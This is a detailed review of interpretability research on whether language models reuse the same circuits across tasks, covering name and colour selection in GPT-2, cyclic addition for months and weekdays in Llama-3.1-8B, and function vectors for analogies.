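The best-known evidence for reuse in a language model comes from two tasks that match much less closely than cloned languages do. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium picks a name from a sentence with how it picks a colour from a list. GPT-2 Medium is a 2019 OpenAI model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each.

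### Choosing a name and choosing a colour

In indirect object identification, a text mentions two people, and then one gives something to the other. After "Then, Alice and Tom had lunch at the café. Tom gave a book to", the next word should be "Alice". GPT-2 Medium scored the right name above the wrong one in all 1,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues used this task to compare English with Chinese.

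In Colored Objects, the prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects and asks for the colour of one of them: "On the table, there is a green cup, a red pen and a brown bowl. What color is the pen?" The single example is enough to make the model always answer with one of the three colours. It picks the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the three.

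Both tasks require copying one word from a short list of candidates, and in both a repeated word determines which one. The tasks are only partly isomorphic, because the repetition rules out "Tom" as the answer in one task but points to a word next to "pen" as the answer in the other.

### The two circuits, head by head

Merullo and colleagues found the circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that tests one route through the network at a time. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "Tom gave" and "Alice gave". They replaced one head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second, held the other heads fixed, and measured how much the right answer's lead shrank. This identified the heads that affect the answer directly. They then looked for earlier heads that affect those heads, and continued working backwards. The search covered only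 attention heads, so neither circuit could include an MLP block.

On the prompt about Alice and Tom, the circuit works in this order:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads respond to the second "Tom". Duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "Tom", and induction heads attend to the word after it.
2. Three inhibition heads pick up that response and write a signal at the end of the prompt that steers later heads away from "Tom".
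3. Mover heads attend from the end of the prompt to the names, and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. With "Tom" suppressed, that is mostly "Alice".
4. One negative mover head attends to "Tom" and lowers its score. Patching this head reduced the lead more than patching any other.

Wang and colleagues described the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022, though in that model the negative mover heads lowered the score of the correct name.

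The colour circuit begins and ends in much the same way, but the middle is different:

| Step | Names | Colours | Same heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Second "Tom" | Second "pen" | Mostly |
| Use it to direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from "Tom" | Content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about | No |
| Copy a candidate | Mover heads copy a name | Mover heads copy a colour | Mostly |
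| Lower a wrong candidate | Negative mover head | Almost no effect | No |

The content gatherer heads attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mainly to the object and the word "color". When Merullo and colleagues blocked this attention, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to a random choice among the three colours. Blocking it in three other heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50 per cent. One mover head supplies 28 per cent of the right colour's lead, while another matters much more for names.

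### Where the 78 per cent comes from

The two circuits have 25 heads in common. The name circuit has four more, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, which makes 29. The colour circuit has three more, the content gatherer heads, which makes 28. Together they contain 25 + 4 + 3 = 32 different heads, so the Jaccard index is

J = 25 / 32 = 0.78

GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of 29 and 28 heads would have an overlap index of about 0.04. The two circuits overlap far more than chance would produce, but the exact amount depends on which heads are counted as part of each circuit. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of the search, the strictest cut-off that still included the heads they had identified for both tasks. They say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

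They also traced two other tasks in the same model. One was completing a range of years, as in "The strike lasted from the year 1641 to the year 16", where any ending above 41 is possible. The other was naming a country's capital. The circuit for years has 18 components and shares three with the name circuit and four with the colour circuit. The circuit for capitals has 16 components and shares four with each. On the same scale as the 0.78, these overlaps are between 0.07 and 0.10.

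That contrast is less sharp than it looks, because half or more of the components in the years and capitals circuits are MLP blocks, which the search for the name and colour circuits excluded. Four of the seven attention heads in the capitals circuit are mover heads that also work on names and colours. Copying an answer into the output seems to be a general function in GPT-2 Medium, so part of the 78 per cent overlap isn't specific to the name and colour tasks.

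Merullo and colleagues were already studying Colored Objects and had noticed that it seemed to need the same strategy as the name task, so the pair wasn't a random choice. The result shows that high overlap can occur, but gives little idea of how often it does.

The overlap also shrank in larger models. Among the ten heads with the most direct effect on each answer, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for the name task behaved the same way on colour prompts, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head. Other heads just had larger direct effects on the colour answers. The larger model may follow much the same steps for both tasks but rely on different heads.

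### Repairing the colour task

The inhibition heads are active on colour prompts, but they don't help. They attend to all three colours and to the answer from the solved example, so they suppress the right colour along with the wrong ones. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first word of the prompt, so it has little effect.

Merullo and colleagues asked what would happen if these four heads behaved as they do on names. They forced each one to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, which in the example are "green" and "brown":

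| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The negative mover head | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Every prompt that the model had answered correctly before the change stayed correct.

The jump in accuracy is weak evidence by itself of a common mechanism. The researchers directed the heads to the two wrong colours, which left only one other option. The negative mover head lowers the score of anything it attends to, so it would improve accuracy here even if the two tasks had nothing else in common.

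The inhibition heads are more informative, because in the name task they work mainly by changing what the mover heads attend to. If the same connection operates in the colour task, forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads attend to those colours less. In the experiment, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. One inhibition head also lowers the wrong colours' scores directly, but too weakly to explain the improvement.

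The repair is stronger evidence than the overlap, because two tasks can use the same heads for different purposes. It tested a specific prediction, derived from the names task, about what one group of heads does to another, and the prediction held on the colours task. The evidence would be stronger still with a comparison in which four unrelated heads had their attention forced onto the wrong colours, but Merullo and colleagues don't report one.

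The repair also shows a connection that the model could use for colours but does not use on its own. Without the repair, GPT-2 Medium reuses its detection and copying heads but gets no benefit from its inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object is in question arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use it, because the content gatherer heads sit in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13.

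### Circuits that unrelated tasks share

Two tasks may also share components only because the model uses those components for almost everything it does. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, using six tasks that included indirect object identification, two-digit addition, true-or-false logic and school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of those lists. They did this for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and separately for individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They ran both versions with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both methods estimate the effect of patching each part without patching it, but they use different rules to trace credit back through the network.

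They then switched off each circuit in turn and measured accuracy on all six tasks:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five circuits

If performance on a task drops by 50 percentage points when its own circuit is removed and by an average of 45 when other circuits are removed, the task's gap is 5 points. The researchers also measured consistency, the share of a single example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.

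| Parts | Scoring method | Average specificity gap | Median consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

When circuits consisted of whole components, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own, so these circuits are stable but not very specific to a task. When circuits consisted of neurons, ablating the task's own did far more harm than ablating another's. But few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next, so a neuron circuit leaves out most of what happens on any one example. Replacing the ablated activity with its average instead of zeros gave similar results.

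Much of this overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. In Gemma 2, EAP-IG returned identical circuits for indirect object identification and true-or-false logic. Only 26 of the 234 components in the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 are MLP blocks, but they made up almost all of the top tenth.

The overlap also depended on the scoring method. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A high overlap can therefore reflect the kind of component a method tends to select.

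Li and Subramani argue that the 78 per cent overlap can't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. The objection is partly fair, because Merullo and colleagues never switched off one task's heads and measured the damage to the other task or to an unrelated third. But their count excluded MLP blocks, so general-purpose MLP blocks can't be the source of the 25 shared heads. The same model's circuits for years and capitals also shared far fewer heads with the circuits for these two tasks.

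The finer test is also inconclusive. Of the six tasks, indirect object identification was the only one where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The neurons all belong to MLP blocks, while the known circuit for this task consists of attention heads. A fair test would have to divide the heads into smaller parts.

### Many circuits for one task

Any comparison between the circuits for two tasks assumes that each task has one circuit to compare. But a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* showed. For indirect object identification, the variants included sentences with three people instead of two, and single letters in place of names. Across four tasks and three models, the pairs of variants divided as follows:

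| Result for a pair of variants | All four tasks | Indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 3 |
| Only one circuit works on the other variant | 86 | 14 |
| Neither works on the other variant | 7 | 4 |

A circuit for "indirect object identification" may therefore apply to only one style of prompt. The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether each would work on the other's prompt variant. The median Jaccard index for connections was 0.54 when both circuits worked on the other variant, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

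A faithful circuit can also contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. But when the researchers searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of the two tasks, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. The high scores would have seemed to confirm a single mechanism to someone who mistook the mixture for one task.

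The opposite mistake is to treat different circuits as different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept one task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each model was given five words and a target, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and had to produce the target. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of language models with public training data.

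In the largest model, the connections of two circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.385 when the circuits were found with words of similar frequency, and 0.366 when the words differed in frequency. Even drawing a new sample of similarly common words changed over 40 per cent of a circuit's connections. The differences between circuits had little to do with word frequency. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands reached at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance. Internal states from one band also worked in place of states from another.

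To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. The tests did find a difference in function in these networks, but they could still miss a very small difference between frequency bands, or one inside a single head.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately searched GPT-2 for different circuits for indirect object identification. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for using the same connections. This produced the two circuits mentioned earlier, which share only 4.1 per cent of their connections. Each produced the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Across 20 such searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

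With only those 11 connections, however, the network still chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. With only three connections, forming a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, its accuracy was 86.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Cutting any one of the three in the full network had almost no effect, but cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31 per cent.

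The researchers argue that even this small core isn't essential. When they excluded it from the search, they still found good circuits for prompts with the two names in one order and others for the reverse order, but they couldn't find one that handled both. Nearly disjoint circuits can therefore be equally faithful, but even when circuits share a low percentage of connections, those few can account for much of the circuits' performance.

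### What still holds for names and colours

These results weaken the 78 per cent figure as a measure of how much mechanism two tasks share. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, it comes from a single search per task, counts whole heads, and has no statistical controls. Different prompts or another search method might have given a different number. Low overlap would be just as hard to interpret, since Desai and Pendharkar found with cyclic lists that patching activity between tasks can work even when their circuits have little in common.

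These problems affect the repair less because it requires only that particular heads affect others in a particular way, not that the circuit be unique or complete. Merullo and colleagues tested this by changing those heads and measuring the effect. So there is good evidence that GPT-2 Medium uses some of the same heads to copy names and colours, and that its inhibition heads can redirect the copying in both tasks. The claims that the tasks share 78 per cent of a mechanism and that larger models use the same heads for both lack good evidence.

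### Combining circuits for editing strings

If circuits are reusable parts, it should sometimes be possible to put two together and get a third ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a transformer of 58 million weights that they had trained to edit strings of symbols. It learned ten operations, including these six, shown here on the string A B C D:

| Operation | Result |
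|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, they trained a mask over the activity of individual neurons, much as Csordás and colleagues did with weights. They fixed neurons outside the mask at their average activity.

Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30, but the reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more with one another, at 0.36 to 0.42. Mondorf and colleagues measured 0.42 for reverse and swap. Each of those circuits contains 16 per cent of the neurons, so the index would be only about 0.09 by chance. The extra overlap didn't make the circuits interchangeable, since the reverse circuit got only 1 per cent of swaps right and the swap circuit got 27 per cent of reversals right. The repeat and copy circuits overlapped less, at 0.27, yet the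 repeat circuit copied correctly 90 per cent of the time. The copy circuit never repeated correctly, even though copying the input twice would have given the right answer.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either one. The clearest success came from repeat and reverse:

| Circuit | Echo | Copy | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 6% | 90% | 86% | 12% |
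| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both merged | 78% | 80% | 69% | 10% |

The merged circuit could reliably echo a string, which neither circuit could do alone. Merging swap and reverse also raised accuracy on shift to 33 per cent, from 7 per cent for swap alone and 0 per cent for reverse alone.

However, the merged circuit didn't simply combine the abilities of its parts. It lost almost all of its ability to reverse, perhaps partly because the neurons outside it stayed at their averages for the repeat task. The full network had also already learned to echo in training, and did it almost perfectly. Some of the improvement could therefore come from restoring more of the network rather than from combining a procedure for repeating with one for reversing.

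## Adding to weekdays, months and hours

Names and colours match only in part, so it is hard to say how much of one mechanism a model could have reused for the other. Questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and "What day is three days after Friday?" match more closely, because both require adding a number to a position in a cycle and starting again when it ends. The cycles differ in length, with 7 weekdays, 12 months and 24 hours.

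### A circle for each cycle

A model could add to weekdays, months and hours by storing each cycle as a circle and moving around it. On a circle of months, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so August, the eighth month, is at 240 degrees. Adding six months is a turn of 180 degrees, which leads to 420 degrees, the same point as 60 degrees, where February is. The model would never compute 8 + 6 = 14, and it would need a different circle for weekdays and another for hours.

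In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles in several models. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts like "Two days from Monday is", then moved "Monday" to a different position on the circle and set the rest of the activity for that word to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activity for the word. They concluded that the circles are the basic unit of the calculation.

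However, they made the change before the model had combined "Monday" with "two". The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the circle to identify the day, but not how it does the addition. A model can also have the circles without being able to do the task. GPT-2 has them for weekdays and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing.

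The weekday circle may be seven separate states rather than a continuous path. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activity around the circle at a steady speed. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. A model could still calculate on the circle by jumping from one state to the next.

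### Earlier evidence of shared parts

Earlier work suggested that models use some of the same machinery for different ordered lists. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn an item into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". They tested heads on eight lists, including numbers, days, months and letters, and counted a head as a successor head if it produced the correct next item for more than half of the items overall. They found successor heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion weights.

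In Pythia-1.4B, the input to the best of these heads contained features for the last digit of an item's position. The feature for 2 was active for "2", "32", "February" and "second". Gould and colleagues trained a simple readout of this digit on numbers alone, and it was right for 94 of 102 items from the other lists. When they replaced the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the feature for 7, the head produced "eighth". Swaps to a higher digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months, but they failed for days and letters.

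*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compared the circuits GPT-2 Small uses to continue sequences of months, numerals and number words. The month texts described people born in February, March and April. Four attention heads mattered in all three circuits. One detects members of a sequence, another carries that information to the end of the text, and a third is a successor head. An MLP block then seems to do most of the computation that finds the next item.

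Lan and colleagues also removed the heads in the months circuit of a larger model, Llama-2-7B. The model then failed all 50 of their two-digit additions, compared with 32.8 per cent when they removed random heads. Continuing a list of months and adding numbers therefore depend on some of the same heads, but the model could be using those heads for almost every task. Continuing a list also requires only one step at a time, so a model might do it without being able to add six to August.

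### From August to 8 to 14 to February

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers the question about August with ordinary addition. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the same for hours and apparently for weekdays. Ben plays the number game in a similar way, by translating the problem into one he can already solve and then translating the answer back.

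Feucht and colleagues looked for where the addition happens by searching the residual stream for a few directions that carry one part of the question, such as the starting month. They adjusted the directions until swapping the activity along them between two questions changed only that part. For example, copying the activity along the starting-month directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October.

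They ran separate searches for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=". The table shows how often the exchange had the intended effect at the last token of the prompt, on either side of the MLP block in layer 18:

| Task | Start, before the block | Number to add, before the block | Answer, after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
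| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just after this block, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs into an answer in all four tasks. The inputs to plain sums were harder to separate, perhaps because the model had already begun to combine them.

The circle of months was missing at this point. Feucht and colleagues found it at the word "August" throughout the model, but couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Still, the four tasks could use the same block but different adders, since an MLP block has thousands of neurons and could contain several.

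### Exchanging sums and months

Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the model's activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across sums of different sizes, this worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40 per cent of the time.

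In the reverse experiment, they inserted activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model then tended to answer 14. Over 60 per cent of such patches produced the expected number, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. None made the model more likely to name a month.

This experiment also distinguishes addition from movement around a circle of 12. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be the same point on that circle. But activity from questions with these two sums produced different numbers, so the model hadn't yet discarded the extra 12. The separate searches are also less of a concern here, because Feucht and colleagues didn't train any of them to make patching between tasks work.

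The results for weekdays were less clear than those for months. Activity from a weekday question produced a number 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, a different numbering, with Saturday as 0, worked best. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They chose both numberings after seeing results, so the patching evidence is weaker for weekdays than for months. The unclear numbering might also explain why Gould and colleagues' digit features failed on days.

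### Several circles for one number

The sum itself is stored on circles, but their sizes suit decimal numbers rather than months. A Fourier feature records where a number falls in a repeating pattern. If the pattern repeats every T numbers, the number n becomes the point

(cos(360° × n / T), sin(360° × n / T))

With a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 are all at 144 degrees, so this circle records only the last digit. A period of 2 records whether a number is odd or even. To add two numbers, we add their angles on each circle and drop any full turns:

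| Period | 8 (August) | 6 | Total | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, … |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34, 54, … |

Of the numbers up to 33, only 14 fits every row. Longer periods can separate it from 34 and 54.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) had already found features with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. These features form a kind of helix when combined with a straight line that tracks a number's size. In GPT-J, replacing the activity for a number with its position on the fitted helix had 86 per cent as much effect on sums as inserting the real activity.

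Feucht and colleagues trained readouts for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 only on plain sums, then used them to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Moving the features to the angles for 6 should produce June instead. On average, the intended answers became much more likely in every task.

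These periods may also explain the answers that were 100 too high. All six divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 are at the same angle on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it adds months, because the sums are always small.

Besides the features, other information in the model must also affect the answer. Feucht and colleagues had to make the features ten times as strong as usual, and the change still largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January".

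### The 28 addition neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output goes mostly into the directions that carry the answer. They found 28 for plain sums, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that MLP block. By the same standard, 26 neurons mattered for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

Each neuron in this block multiplies two readings of its input. In one neuron with a period of 5, one reading is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product is large when both conditions hold, as in "six hours after 15:00", where the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Other neurons respond to other combinations. Each neuron pushes the model's activity in some direction on the period-5 circle, and together these pushes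 point roughly to the correct remainder.

To test whether the tasks need these neurons, Feucht and colleagues switched them off. They also tried switching off every other neuron in the block:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left on | Only the 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
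| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Removing these 28 neurons did much more harm than removing over 99 per cent of the block's neurons, so general damage can't explain this pattern. The model kept some accuracy without the 28, which suggests that other parts of it can also help. Feucht and colleagues picked the cut-off for the 28 by eye. They think it missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 lowered accuracy mainly when both numbers in a sum were large.

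Individual neurons had the effects that the Fourier account predicts. Two of them encode whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just those two made the model more likely to miss the correct month by one, an error that gives the wrong parity.

Llama-3.1-8B therefore meets all three standards for using the same mechanism across these tasks. It uses many of the same neurons for each task, follows the same steps to reach a sum, and can use activity from one task in another. The evidence covers only the addition step in a single model, and only questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model converts a sum such as 14 to February, and that step may be separate for each cycle.

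### When the sum is right and the month is wrong

Llama-3.1-8B got every month question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when it was higher. Accuracy fell similarly for hours, from 100 to 61 per cent, and for weekdays, from 95 to 65 per cent. If the model simply moved around a circle, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January".

Many of these errors seem to come after the addition. For example, the model gives the wrong answer to "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the right answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues patched activity from such failed questions into plain sums, the model gave the correct sum for the original question in 63 per cent of cases. It had often done the shared addition step correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

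### Low overlap in Qwen

By contrast, Desai and Pendharkar found that the circuits for different cycles in Qwen2.5-7B shared few neurons, with a median Jaccard index of 0.122. Their seven usable cycles were months, weekdays, letters, digits, clock positions, musical notes and the columns of a chessboard. For each cycle, they trained a mask to find a small set of neurons in layer 20 that could account for most of that layer's contribution to the task.

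The researchers zeroed one task's neurons while the network did another task, which reduced the right answer's lead, and then patched in activity from the first task. The patch restored more of the lost lead when both tasks used the same step, of one or two places, than when the steps differed. The difference in the fraction restored was 0.651 across 42 ordered pairs of tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838).

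The 0.651 advantage depends heavily on the choice of control. Desai and Pendharkar also tried two other controls, activity from the opposite side of the cycle and a random set of neurons. Averaged over all three, the advantage was only 0.252, which implies that the other two fell short of the matched activity by only about 0.05 on average. The contrast is good evidence that the wrong step does harm, but weaker evidence that the neurons they found carry the right one.

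There are other reasons for caution. Only three of the seven masks preserved at least 80 per cent of the layer's contribution on new prompts, though all had to do so on the prompts used to choose them. A restoration score can also exaggerate a small effect, because Desai and Pendharkar included questions where the lead had fallen by as little as 0.05. They also couldn't predict which pairs of tasks would transfer best. Transfer had a correlation of 0.031 with their measure of how similarly two circuits moved around their circles, and neuron overlap predicted it no better.

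### Whether the two results conflict

The overlap in Llama was much higher. All 16 neurons for months are among the 28 for plain sums, a Jaccard index of 0.57. But Feucht and colleagues looked for every neuron that contributes strongly to the answer, while Desai and Pendharkar looked for a small set that is enough by itself. If a model has redundant neurons, two searches for a small sufficient set can return different neurons even when the tasks share a mechanism. Csordás and colleagues' masks for double addition had the same limitation.

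In their own test, Desai and Pendharkar counted only questions on which removing the first task's neurons reduced the right answer's lead. The two tasks' sets of neurons had little overlap, so the second task was probably relying to some extent on neurons that its own mask had left out.

The models may still work differently. Desai and Pendharkar matched questions by how far around the cycle they start. Wednesday is two sevenths of the way through a week that begins on Monday, so it would go with April, a quarter of the way through the year. Two months after April is June, the sixth month. If the patched activity carried the sum 6, Qwen should answer "Saturday", the sixth day, instead of "Friday", two days after Wednesday. The success of matched steps suggests that the activity carried the instruction to move two places rather than a finished sum. A model could share both that instruction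 and an adder between tasks, or it could use some other method for such short steps.

Desai and Pendharkar's ten usable comparisons in an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B don't resolve the question, partly because they were made at layer 14, four layers before the addition neurons. A better test would patch Qwen's activity on month questions into plain sums and check whether the activity from "six months after August" produces 14 there too.

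## Analogies between word pairs and between stories in language models

Questions about weekdays and months share a structure because both lists have a fixed order. The two halves of "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" share only the relation "author of", which does not appear in the prompt. According to structure-mapping theory, people represent such relations separately from the objects they connect, then match the two sides by their relations. To use an old solution on a new problem, people must also recall the old solution. A language model could do any one of these three things without the others.

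### Finding a relation and applying it

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) gave three models analogies like the one about Jane Austen. For each model, they kept only the analogies where it could correctly complete a prompt for each fact, such as "The author of *1984* is", but could not complete the analogy without the first pair. They then compared 500 analogies that each model got right with 500 that it got wrong.

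First, they stopped the end of the prompt from attending to one earlier item at a time. Blocking attention to the first title had little effect, but blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle-to-upper layers often changed the answer. By those layers, the author's name seems to contain the information the model needs from the first pair.

To find out what information an activation carries, the researchers used Patchscopes, which inserts the activation into a new prompt and has the model describe it. The new prompt contained solved examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "*Persuasion* is to", followed by the activation for "Jane Austen". If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They could recover facts about the people and works whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but they found the relation much less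 often when the model had failed.

This method may overstate what the activation contains, because the new prompt names *Persuasion* again. The model could recognise Jane Austen from the activation and work out the relation afresh. But the model also knew the facts in the failed analogies, so this shortcut should have worked about as well for them. The gap between successful and failed analogies suggests that the activation contains some information about the relation.

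Some failures seem to come later, when the model has to apply the relation. Lee and colleagues took failed analogies for three relations and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy that the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the activity at the second item (such as "Jane Austen") to the word "as":

| Failed analogies corrected | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
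|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By patching, out of the rest | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| In total | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

The patching figures are for whichever combination of layers worked best, and Lee and colleagues report no control that patched in unrelated activity. Part of the gain may therefore come from trying many patches and keeping the best.

### Moving a relation to another prompt

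If a model represents a relation separately from its objects, researchers should be able to move it to a different prompt. Todd and colleagues did this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They used prompts with worked examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and corrupted versions in which the examples follow no pattern, such as "house → cold, eagle → small". They then restored one attention head's usual activity at a time in the corrupted prompt and measured

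effect of a head = P(right answer with the head restored) − P(right answer without it)

A small set of attention heads had large effects across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. Adding the antonym vector to a model's activity on the prompt "fast:", which contains no examples, can make the model answer "slow".

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, asked whether these vectors represent only the relation. They tested Llama 3.1 on the same relations using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For open questions, the vectors grouped by relation in both languages. For multiple-choice questions, the vectors all grouped together, even for different relations such as "opposite" and "category".

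The researchers then searched for heads that respond to the relation whatever the format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and correlated these similarities with a table that has 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for the rest. They called the summed output of the heads with the highest correlations a concept vector. The vectors' stability across formats proves little, because the researchers chose the heads for it, so the vectors' effects are more informative.

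In a follow-up with seven relations and four models, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this on prompts that mix antonyms with translations into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the French word a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. They then added antonym vectors taken from different formats. The table shows which token gained most, in percentage points:

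| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector carried both the format and the relation, while the concept vector carried mostly the relation. But in the 2025 experiments, when the prompt had no examples, the 70-billion-weight model answered correctly 58 per cent of the time with function vectors and only 2 per cent with concept vectors. A concept vector seems to strengthen a relation already in the prompt rather than start the task on its own.

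The two kinds of vector also come from different heads. In each of the four models, the 20 best heads for one kind and the 20 best for the other had between zero and four in common. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activity from one format into another, they again found the function-vector heads, not the concept-vector heads. So a model can use the same heads for antonyms in two formats even though the activity in those heads is nearly unrelated. They also cite *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), which extended function vectors beyond worked examples, as evidence that a model represents a task differently depending on how the task is presented.

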